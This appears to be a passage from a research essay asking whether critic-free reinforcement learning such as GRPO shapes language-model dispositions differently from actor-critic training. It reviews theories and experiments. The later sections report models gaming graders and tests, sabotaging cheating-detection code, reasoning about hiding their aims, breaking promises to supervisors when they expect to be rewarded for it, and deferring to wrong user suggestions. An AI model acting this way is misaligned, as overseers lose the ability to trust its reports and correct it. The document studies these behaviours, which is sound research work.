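Byrnes doesn't apply this account to language models. He calls them and reinforcement learning agents "profoundly different algorithm classes". In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he explains that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. A model that sees the letter "a" come next in some text becomes more likely to write "a" there. Nothing in the brain does this, because seeing someone move is different from sending commands to one's own muscles. People copy others when they want to. They may try skateboarding if someone they admire takes it up, or avoid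 it if someone they despise does.

Byrnes therefore attributes about 99% of a language model's competent behaviour to imitation. He illustrates this with guesses about how often a model would produce a difficult proof: once in 10⁵⁰ attempts before any training, 0.1% of the time after pretraining, 1% after training on human preferences, and 30% after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Pretraining supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 powers of ten gained, or 95%. But counting in powers of ten can make a large change in behaviour look trivial. If reinforcement learning raised the rate at which a chatbot agreed with mistaken users from 10% to 90%, that would count as less than one power of ten.

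Steven Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning can make language models worse. In his view, pretraining on human text produces a lot of niceness that lasts and a little that would turn to betrayal if the chance arose, though these proportions are a rough sketch. Training on human preferences removes rude and incoherent answers but doesn't separate lasting niceness from the treacherous kind. Training on problems with checkable answers favours whatever succeeds, which he expects to make ruthless behaviour more common. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, he discusses this stage as a "thin layer" of consequentialism, meaning a tendency to choose actions for their results.

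None of these claims about language models involves a critic. The concern is that training selects for success by any means, which GRPO does as much as PPO. Byrnes's more alarming prediction, that AI will by default be callously indifferent to people, is mainly about brain-like systems that nobody has built. He expects them in 5 to 25 years but says they could arrive earlier or later than that.

### Turner's argument about reward

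Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a system trained with reward won't necessarily come to want reward and seize control of the signal if it can. Many people had assumed that it would. His main example is a robot rewarded by the press of a button when it puts rubbish in a bin.

1. *Reward changes the learner.* This needs learning from outcomes and a single signal that reaches many connections.
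2. *The update strengthens whatever processing led to the reward.* This needs nothing further.
3. *Early in training, that processing is about rubbish.* The robot has no concept of reward yet. This is an assumption about the learner and has nothing to do with dopamine.
4. *By the time the robot understands the button, it has other aims.* If it foresees that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish, it has a reason not to. This needs foresight, but not a learned estimate of reward.

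Turner concluded that such systems won't primarily value reward. He calls a system a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

The REINFORCE rule changes each connection to a single model neuron by α(r − b)(y − p)x, where α is the learning rate. Suppose that firing makes the robot grab something. One input is active when rubbish is in view, so its x is 1. Another would be active if the robot were representing its own reward, but it isn't, so its x is 0. The neuron had a 30% chance of firing (p = 0.3), it fires (y = 1), and the reward r exceeds the baseline b by 0.5. The connection from the rubbish input grows by α × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35α. The connection from the reward input doesn't change, however large the reward, because its x is 0.

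The argument fits critic-free training well. A critic would change the number that multiplies (y − p)x, but when (y − p)x is zero, the product is zero whatever that number is.

The argument is weak because, by the same calculation, if the robot happened to be representing its reward when it grabbed the rubbish, the connection between that representation and the grabbing would also grow by 0.35α. Turner describes credit assignment as picking out the thoughts responsible for a reward, but GRPO does not do this within a response.

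This matters for language models because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner noted in 2022 that he hadn't analysed this case. In December 2025, he conceded that language models may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen, and said he now considered reward optimizers more likely. He still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning wouldn't produce one on its own. He also distinguished wanting reward from exploiting a badly specified task, such as by hard-coding a test's expected answers. A model can learn to do that without representing reward.

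Other researchers object that training should eventually favour reward-seeking, whatever a system values at first. If a grader sometimes gives high marks to persuasive but wrong answers, a policy that works out what the grader will like will score slightly higher than one that just tries to do the task. Turner replies that training that selects for reward also selects for everything that accompanies it. If the goal in every training maze is red, for example, training favours seeking red things as much as seeking reward. That is a fair reply when doing the task earns the most reward, but the objection is about cases where it doesn't, and human graders regularly make mistakes. Whether a model learns to seek reward or to do the task would then depend on how often those mistakes occur, how easily the model finds them, and what it already tends to do.

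Turner also rejects an argument based on mathematical proofs that some algorithms find the best possible policy. One of them, value iteration, repeatedly updates the value of each situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. If a drug on the other side of the world gave an enormous reward, its value would spread back through the situations leading to it until the learner set off to get it. Turner answers that the proofs hold only if the learner covers every possibility, and a real robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

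Without bootstrapping, value doesn't spread back in this way. GRPO can strengthen only what the model actually writes, but training involves so many attempts that this gives limited protection against rare tricks. A trick that a model tries once in 10,000 responses would appear in about 0.08% of groups of eight, or about 800 groups in a million.

A critic matters most to Turner's conclusion when the system uses it to choose actions. Some people who dispute his argument point to programs such as AlphaZero, which search through possible moves and favour those with high predicted reward. Such a program seems to aim at reward, or at least at whatever its value function rates highly. Turner directed his argument at policy-gradient methods. He expected it to extend to some systems that plan, but he agreed that one designed to search explicitly for the most reward would be an exception.

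### Shards and human values

Quintin Pope and Turner's shard theory extends this reasoning to people. A *shard* is a set of influences on decisions that grew out of similar past rewards and becomes active in similar situations. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet up or tell a joke. Over time, these thoughts form a friendship shard.

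Pope and Turner assume that most of the cortex starts out with random local connections, so genes can't directly specify values about things like death or freedom. They also assume that the brain learns a model of the world by prediction. Neither assumption involves a critic. Their third assumption, that the brain strengthens thoughts that led to reward, requires learning from outcomes, but not a critic. They take no position on which algorithm the brain uses to do this.

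Shard theory's main example is a baby who likes apple juice. At first she learns to grab a pouch in front of her. Later, she happens to turn around, sees a pouch and drinks from it, so she becomes more likely to turn around when she knows there is juice behind her. Eventually, a juice shard favours plans that her model of the world predicts will lead to juice. It wouldn't favour a plan to stimulate her reward circuits with a wire, because she would then drink less juice.

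REINFORCE could produce this if the reward for drinking reinforced the turn as well as the grab. In TD learning, the sight of the pouch would itself reinforce the turn, even if an adult then took the pouch away. Secondary reinforcement isn't essential here because only a few seconds pass between the turn and the juice.

A critic is harder to do without in the examples about adults. A person may decide to meet a friend hours before the friend's smile provides the reward. In Turner's essay, the taste of pizza strengthens the earlier thought that the pizza shop is nearby and the decision to take out a wallet. If traces at synapses fade within seconds, something else has to connect the reward to these earlier thoughts and decisions. Secondary reinforcement could do this, with arrival at the shop reinforcing the walk there. Remembering the earlier decision when the reward comes might also work.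 Pope and Turner say they haven't yet dealt with learned reinforcers, and they suggest that people develop better ways of assigning credit than the ones they start with.

A language model in training doesn't have this problem, so the claim that reward strengthens whatever came before it is more accurate for GRPO than for the people Pope and Turner use as examples.

The theory's best support is that people's values depend on context. Many people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a drowning child but wouldn't donate the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Pope and Turner say this is because most rewards for helping children came face to face. They also explain why someone might avoid the sweets aisle, which makes little sense for a person with one fixed set of preferences. But they came up with these explanations after the behavior was already known, and someone with enough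 freedom to choose which past rewards are relevant could use the theory to explain many other patterns.

Pope and Turner also leave it unclear how shards influence choices. They describe shards as bidding for and against plans. One reader asked how this differs from AlphaGo, whose value network could also give different ratings in different contexts. A bid could be an estimate of future reward, in which case shard theory includes a value function, or it could be only a learned push toward certain plans, which a policy could produce without such an estimate. Pope and Turner lean toward the second reading, since they say the juice shard favours juice and not the reward that juice brings.

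*Shard Theory*, an essay that compares the theory with research on human learning, finds that it captures conditioning but leaves out much else. People direct their attention according to conscious goals, so a person on a diet may reach for juice and then stop. They also get most of the ideas behind their long-term plans from other people. A dog raised like a child would still end up with different values. Pope and Turner could attribute that difference to different innate rewards and learning abilities, but then experience explains less. Studies of twins also suggest that genes influence political attitudes. Turner replies that genes could affect how people learn without containing the attitudes themselves.

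Turner gives a case in which people partly fail to fit his own account. He expects that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes a related puzzle about what reward corresponds to in people. It should be something simple and innate if it is to act as a training signal, but it should also be of basic value to a person if it is to count as what they are trying to achieve. A burst of dopamine doesn't obviously meet the second condition.

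*Two Notions of a Goal* (2025), a reply to Turner, distinguishes the states an agent aims for from the measure used to score its success. The two are easier to distinguish in a chatbot with fixed weights than in a person, who learns and acts at the same time.

### Sutskever on emotions

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested in November 2025 that emotions may act as something like a value function, or adjust one in ways that evolution has built in. His example, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), was a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions.

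This needs a predictor of how well things will turn out and a brain that uses its predictions to choose. The case fits both ideas, but it is one patient's story, and the damage that removed his emotions could have impaired other things. It also concerns decision-making rather than learning. If evolution built in the emotions, they are partly like Barto's fixed source of reward and only partly like a critic, which has to learn its estimates.

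Sutskever saw no good equivalent in AI because value functions weren't prominent in current practice. He said a value function could help before anything grades the finished answer. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Likewise, a model that gave up on an approach after a thousand steps could learn immediately not to try it again. Learning before the final grade requires bootstrapping as well as a critic.

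Patel mentioned that DeepSeek doubted a model could learn such estimates for long reasoning. Sutskever thought deep learning could learn them and expected developers to use value functions in the future. The successful critics of 2026 support his view that such estimates can be learned, although they bootstrap much less than his example would require.

He didn't think a value function would give models fundamentally new abilities. Whatever developers can do with one, he said, "you can do without, just more slowly". That is right on average for a critic used only as a baseline, but too simple for one that bootstraps from wrong estimates. A system that uses its critic while choosing may also behave differently from one that doesn't, even with the same training.

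Sutskever thinks a deeper problem is that models generalize much worse than people, and he partly credits the human value function for the difference. He argues that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without a teacher scoring every move because the teenager can already tell how badly the driving is going. But this argument is about learning efficiently, and it doesn't imply that a model without a critic can't acquire stable dispositions.

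### What each theory loses without a critic

| Theory | What it needs from a critic | For a model trained without one |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences are a critic's estimates | a learned predictor, secondary reinforcement, and values consulted when choosing | loses its main premises |
| Byrnes on people and brain-like AI | a learned predictor and values consulted when choosing | doesn't apply; its AI predictions concern future systems |
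| Byrnes on language models | nothing | unaffected |
| Turner on reward | nothing | unaffected, though pretraining weakens one premise |
| Shard theory, applied to AI | nothing, if shards aren't value estimates | mostly unaffected |
| Shard theory's examples of adults | probably secondary reinforcement, or memory in its place | these examples are about people |
| Sutskever on emotions | a predictor whose estimates guide choices | no direct equivalent from training |
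| Sutskever on training | a learned predictor and bootstrapping | learning is slower |

Bringing back a critic only as a baseline would restore few of the missing premises. The theory that preferences are a critic's estimates would describe a chatbot only if developers let the critic's later estimates reinforce earlier steps and then kept the critic running after training, as Liu and colleagues did.

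## What dispositions does critic-free training produce?

Turner's argument and shard theory both assume that reward strengthens whatever led to it, whether or not anyone meant to encourage it. Researchers can test this by rewarding one thing and measuring what else changes in a model. Many of these experiments use GRPO. Some of the most striking come from companies that haven't disclosed their algorithm, so they are evidence about reinforcement learning in general but not about training without a critic.

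### Pigeons and closing remarks

In 1948, the psychologist B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where food arrived at regular intervals, whatever the bird did. Six of the eight pigeons developed rituals. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. Skinner thought each bird had happened to be making its movement when food arrived, and that the food had strengthened the habit. He called this superstition. John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and found that most birds ended up pecking as feeding time approached. Some of Skinner's rituals may therefore have been anticipation of food rather than accidents of timing.

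GRPO wouldn't make a model superstitious under Skinner's conditions, because the advantages are all zero when every response in a group gets the same reward. When rewards vary, though, every token in a response that scores above the group average gets the same credit, including tokens that didn't help.

Suppose a model works through the equations on a quarter of its problems, always getting the right answer, and guesses on the rest, always getting a wrong one. In 400 of 1,000 responses, it adds "A neat result" after its answer, too late to affect the score. Under Dr. GRPO, a correct response gets an advantage of about +0.75 and a wrong one about −0.25.

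| How often the remark appears | Correct responses with it | Wrong responses with it | Their total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time after either method | 100 | 300 | 100 × 0.75 − 300 × 0.25 = 0 |
| 70% after equations, 30% after guesses | 175 | 225 | 175 × 0.75 − 225 × 0.25 = +75 |

In the first row, the remark gains from luck in some groups and loses in others. If the rates stayed fixed for 1,000 groups of eight, chance would typically leave a total of about 18 in one direction or the other, while the correlation in the second row would leave about 525 in the remark's favour. The total from chance grows with the square root of the number of groups and the total from a correlation grows in proportion to it, so chance matters less relative to correlation as more groups are sampled.

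Even in the second row, training doesn't favour including the remark over leaving it out. All worked solutions score 1, so among them the updates for and against the remark cancel on average. The remark becomes more common because worked solutions do. Once the model always works through the equations, the share of its answers that end with the remark has risen from 40% to 70%. Every response then scores 1, so training does nothing to remove the remark.

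A critic would only partly help here. With one-step TD errors and accurate estimates, the remark would get an advantage of zero, because the expected reward doesn't change after the answer. That would remove the random updates to the remark, but training would still make worked solutions more common, and the remark would still end up at 70%.

### Hitchhiking

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give this effect a name and an equation. They borrow the equation from George Price, who used it to describe how natural selection changes the average level of a trait in a population:

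ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here T is the share of responses that have the trait, s is 1 for a response that has it and 0 for one that doesn't, and ω is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. In the example, the full course of training multiplies the probability of worked solutions by 4 and the probability of guesses by 0. The covariance is 0.25 × 4 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, which equals the rise in T from 40% to 70%.

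The equation holds for any update, with or without a critic. It accounts for a change between two versions of a model but, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't forecast the rest of the training run. A forecast would require knowing which traits will correlate with reward later in training.

They first applied GRPO to an artificial policy that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Rewards depended on each action's hidden quality. They also gave some actions a trait that had no effect on reward. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative.

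Their next experiment more closely resembles a chatbot deferring to its users. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, again with group-relative advantages, and included a user's suggested answer in each prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. The suggestions were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates, the researchers tested each model on wrong suggestions. Models followed almost all of them if the suggestions in training had been right at least half the time. Models trained with less accurate suggestions, or with none, hardly followed them at all.

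The questions had four options, so a guess is right 25% of the time. A model that can't do the arithmetic gains nothing by copying suggestions that are right 25% of the time but doubles its score by copying ones that are right half the time, which probably explains where the threshold fell. Copying therefore earned reward, unlike the closing remark. Soubki and colleagues count both kinds of trait as hitchhikers because the reward doesn't target them, but a developer would need different remedies. Harder training questions with unreliable suggestions would stop copying from raising the reward, whereas a useless remark would need a separate penalty.

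A third experiment tracked features inside a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model while GRPO trained it on school maths problems. Features that were initially associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of the change came within three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving afterwards.

### Longer wrong answers

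Some of a model's habits come from the update rule rather than the reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that part of this growth may have occurred because GRPO divides each response's update by its length, though many people took the growth as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer.

When a model has gone wrong and will fail whether it stops soon or rambles on, dividing by answer length makes the penalty per token smaller for the longer answer, so training shifts the model toward rambling. Among correct answers, the shorter one gets the larger reward per token, so training favors stopping sooner.

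The positive and negative advantages in a group add up to zero, so these two pressures cancel unless the text so far gives some sign of whether the model is on the right track. When it does, the model can learn to write briefly when it is doing well and at length when it is stuck. When the researchers removed the division, wrong answers became much shorter.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found the same bias without a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One version of its method fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, while another also trained it away from its wrong ones. The model wrote longer responses when trained with the second version. The cause therefore seems to be how the penalty for a wrong answer spreads over its tokens.

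A critic doesn't prevent this, since popular open-source PPO code contained the same division. Length bias can also arise without that division. *AutoRule* (2025) cites a study that used PPO with response length as the only reward and got models that performed about as well as ones trained with a learned reward model. If human raters, or a network that imitates them, favour long answers, any algorithm that maximizes their scores will teach a model to be wordy. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a badly initialized critic made responses too short.

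### What random rewards can teach

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. This is surprising because random rewards shouldn't teach a model anything, since the pushes for and against each token cancel on average. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under such rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on problems from AIME 2025.

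The Qwen model had an unusual habit of writing short computer programs as part of its reasoning, although nothing ran them. Responses with such programs were more likely to be correct. Training raised the share of these responses from about 65% to more than 90%, even when the rewards were random.

Shao and colleagues attributed the effect to clipping. With ε at 0.2, clipping stops downward pushes on a token that starts with a probability of 90% once it reaches 72%, but never stops upward pushes, because the upper limit would be 108%. A token that starts at 5% has limits at 4% and 6%. Random pushes would then tend to make likely tokens more likely, and this model was already likely to write code.

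Other researchers disagree. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how uncertain the model is about its next token. *Checking the Checkers* reports calculations in which the clipping bias is too small to carry a learning signal, and it also finds that random rewards improve some models outside the Qwen family. Another explanation for Qwen's gains is that the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards push the model to retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning.

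Memorization fits the scores well, because the AIME 2025 problems are newer than the model. It doesn't obviously explain why the model wrote more code. Whatever the cause, the model already wrote code in some of its answers before training, and it came to do so in nearly all of them even though the reward didn't favour code. Someone comparing the model before and after training might have concluded that the reward had taught it to write code.

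*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) went further by training versions of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string followed an instruction to solve a maths problem. When two versions were trained on the same responses with the same random rewards, one changed more than the other. So what a model learns from a reward depends heavily on its starting state.

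### Adding abilities or selecting them

A rare behaviour needs time to become common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model trained with GRPO, borrows another formula from population genetics to predict how fast this happens. Let π be the share of responses that show the behaviour, and let g be how far their rewards sit above those of the alternatives, in standard deviations. Each update then changes the behaviour's log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)), in proportion to

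gπ(1 − π)

This quantity is about 25 times as large when a behaviour appears in half of all responses as when it appears in 1%. If g stays constant, the behaviour takes more than eight times as long to grow from 0.1% to 1% as from 1% to 50%. A developer who read 300 responses before training would have a 74% chance of seeing no example of a behaviour that occurs 0.1% of the time. During training, the developer might see little change for much of the run before the behaviour suddenly became dominant.

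Beam's developers tested the formula on behaviours relevant to safety. How often a behaviour occurred before reinforcement learning helped predict how often it would occur afterwards, although the frequency of some behaviours changed dramatically. Predictions improved when the developers also considered how much the reward favoured each behaviour.

Formulas like this support the view that reinforcement learning mostly selects from what a model can already do. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* also supports it. In that study, the success rates of different reasoning patterns stayed fairly stable during training. The model improved mainly by using the more successful patterns more often, and the changes centred on a small number of critical tokens.

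*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a result that complicates the selection view its title supports. The models had learned from text in which one tool, a key, usually worked and a hammer was sometimes the better choice. They then practised with outcome rewards, using groups of attempts. When 1 in 23 decisions in the text was a switch to the hammer, 9 out of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch, and training closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When the switch was rarer, training strengthened the preference for the key and made the models perform worse than before.

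In one run, though, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The number of times a model had tried the hammer at a given decision barely predicted whether that decision improved. Improvement depended instead on whether the model had learned to switch at all.

GRPO can strengthen only responses that the model writes, but the resulting weight changes also affect its responses to other prompts. After each update, the model also writes some responses that it would almost never have written before, and the next update can strengthen those. Selection can therefore lead to abilities and habits that were not detectable at the start. For dispositions, the effect on other prompts matters more than whether these abilities and habits count as new.

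### From cheating to sabotage

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how quickly GRPO can select a bad habit. The researchers used a checker that accepted some wrong answers and a model that already gave such answers fairly often. Over 20 rounds with 16 responses each, the share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern.

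Other critic-free methods do this too. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to exploit a loophole under both RLOO and GRPO, and needed less and less of its written reasoning to get the reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three critic-free methods on models that handle images as well as text, using a very easily exploited reward. With 2 billion parameters, GRPO was much more resistant to cheating than RLOO and DAPO. With 8 billion, DAPO led to slightly less cheating than GRPO, and RLOO still led to the most. RLOO also reached high rewards fastest in the smaller model, so it may have done worse there partly because it had more time to exploit the loophole. Critic-free methods differ enough from one another that a single comparison between GRPO and PPO would be weak evidence about the effect of critics.

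A model that learns to cheat on one task may change in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model documents about how to cheat on programming tests, such as by making a program quit early with a code that signals success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with an undisclosed algorithm, on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where these tricks worked.

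At about the time the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also got worse on tests unrelated to cheating. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about hiding its aims. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in similar conversations but not on all agent tasks.

The researchers then changed a line in the training prompts to say that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the broader misalignment fell by 75–90%. A plausible explanation is that pretraining had linked cheating against someone's wishes with other kinds of bad behaviour, so strengthening the first also strengthened the rest, while cheating with permission doesn't have the same associations.

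This result is hard to explain if dispositions come from the learning rule alone. Both versions of the training rewarded the same tricks, and a critic would have received the same scores, but the versions differed in what using a trick implied about the model. The new prompt may not remove the problem completely, though. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which models trained this way still generalized badly in some contexts.

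Training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior in other tasks, even when the model doesn't cheat. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its own winnings in repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. The opponent was cooperative, so the model could win more by betraying it. Afterwards, the model was also more selfish in other tests, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger. The study's summary doesn't name the training algorithm.

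Good behaviour can also generalise beyond the training tasks. OpenAI trained a model on realistic conversations about subjects such as health, law and engineering, and rewarded traits like honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare. It describes the method only as a realistic reinforcement learning setup. On over 80% of more than 50 other tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, the model did better than one that had used the same amount of computation.

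### Pleasing the grader

As Turner noted, a model can learn to cheat without representing reward. To measure something closer to wanting reward, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. They call this *reward-seeking*.

The researchers trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. They didn't tell the model directly what the grader likes, because a capable model may recognize such a statement as a test. One copy's documents said that graders reward single quotation marks in code and that users prefer double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither set described a model acting on them. If both copies then wrote code in the style their grader supposedly liked, the model was following the grader's preference over the user's.

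The team applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run meant to improve capabilities. OpenAI hasn't said which algorithm it used, and these versions had no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The models' choices changed much less when the conflict was between two of the other three.

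The method also works for more important choices than punctuation. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

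The version from late in training was more honest than the early one when it expected honesty to be rewarded. Tests run only under that condition would have suggested that training had improved the model.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On short programming problems, the shift toward the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention the tricks these models had learned, so the training seems to have made them more attentive to graders in general.

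The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run. The researchers did check whether late versions of o3 had absorbed the documents better, and found that this didn't account for the results. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result by applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model, before and after its reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3's developers used a variant of GRPO, so critic-free training evidently doesn't always make a model measurably more reward-seeking. But the method takes a lot of adjustment, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result may mean only that the invented documents didn't work.

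Turner argued correctly in 2022 that a model can earn reward without thinking about it. But some language models do represent their graders and act on their beliefs about them, and in o3 this tendency grew during training. Neither finding depends on a critic, which predicts reward for the trainer. These models form their beliefs about the grader from text.

### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

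Reward-seeking has an advantage over narrower habits because it works wherever there is a grader. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simple mathematical model. In this model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still come to dominate when the training tasks are more varied.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose each update multiplies the weight of any strategy it reinforces by 1.01, and training lasts 1,000 updates. A habit that suits one kind of task starts out 100 times as common as reward-seeking, and both earn the same reward on that task. If all the training uses that kind of task, both grow equally and the habit stays 100 times as common. If the updates are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each with its own habit, each habit is reinforced by only 100 updates and grows by a factor of 2.7. Reward-seeking is reinforced by all 1,000 and grows by a factor of about 21,000, which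 makes it about 77 times as common as any one habit.

If reward-seeking instead started 10,000 times as rare, the habits would stay slightly ahead with ten kinds of task but fall behind with twenty. The example ignores that rare behaviours grow slowly under GRPO, which would favour the habits. It also assumes that the same weights produce reward-seeking in every task.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to replace such arguments with measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, separates a change in how common a trait is into the training pressures that caused it. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers checked the framework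 in several reinforcement learning setups.

The prediction implies that broader training may remove narrow tricks but also strengthen reward-seeking. This conflicts with the common advice to broaden training so that a model can't rely on such tricks. OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits suggests that the result also depends on what the varied tasks reward. If a grader actually rewards honesty in every environment, honesty is also a strategy that works in all of them.

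### Testing the critic itself

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a critic. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) comes closer because it includes results for both GRPO and A2C, an actor-critic method. It compares the score from a learned reward model with how often the responses won against others. If the score rises while the win rate falls, the language model is exploiting the reward model.

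| Starting model | A2C, with a critic | GRPO, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | clear exploitation, then collapse | mostly stable, with mild exploitation late in training |
| Llama3.1-8B | no clear exploitation | sustained exploitation |
| Qwen3-4B | no sustained exploitation | no sustained exploitation |

Results with the critic were worse for one model, better for another and no different for the third. But A2C and GRPO differ in more than the critic, and we can't tell from a falling win rate how a model would treat users in a new situation. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which adapted simple grid games for language models, concludes that such exploitation comes from optimizing an imperfect reward with a capable model rather than from particular training choices. That would fit the mixed results in the table.

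A controlled comparison would train several copies of one model on the same prompts, with the same grader and number of responses per update. Some copies would use Dr. GRPO. Others would use a critic with λ = 1, which supplies only a baseline, and the rest would use a critic with a lower λ, which also bootstraps. The researchers would either omit clipping and division by length or standard deviation from every run or apply them identically. The grader should have a known flaw, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user.

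After training, researchers would run every copy without its critic and measure how often it defers to wrong suggestions, how long its answers are, whether it cheats on new tasks, and how its behavior changes with what it believes about its grader. They should compare copies that have reached the same reward as well as copies that have had the same number of updates. Otherwise, a method that learns faster would seem to produce worse dispositions.

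Each method would also need many runs. If the rate of cheating typically varied by 10 percentage points between runs of the same method, detecting a 10-point difference between two methods with 80% reliability would take about 16 runs of each. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 63 runs of each. That many runs would be affordable with small models but not with the largest ones.

With large batches and small steps, the baseline proof implies almost no difference between Dr. GRPO and the critic at λ = 1. If a difference appeared only with small batches, noise would be the likely cause. Of the three methods, only the bootstrapping critic could produce something new, through secondary reinforcement. To test for this, the researchers could change the task halfway through training so that passing a set of visible tests no longer predicts a good final score. They could then check whether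 only the models with the bootstrapping critic go on learning to pass those tests for a while.
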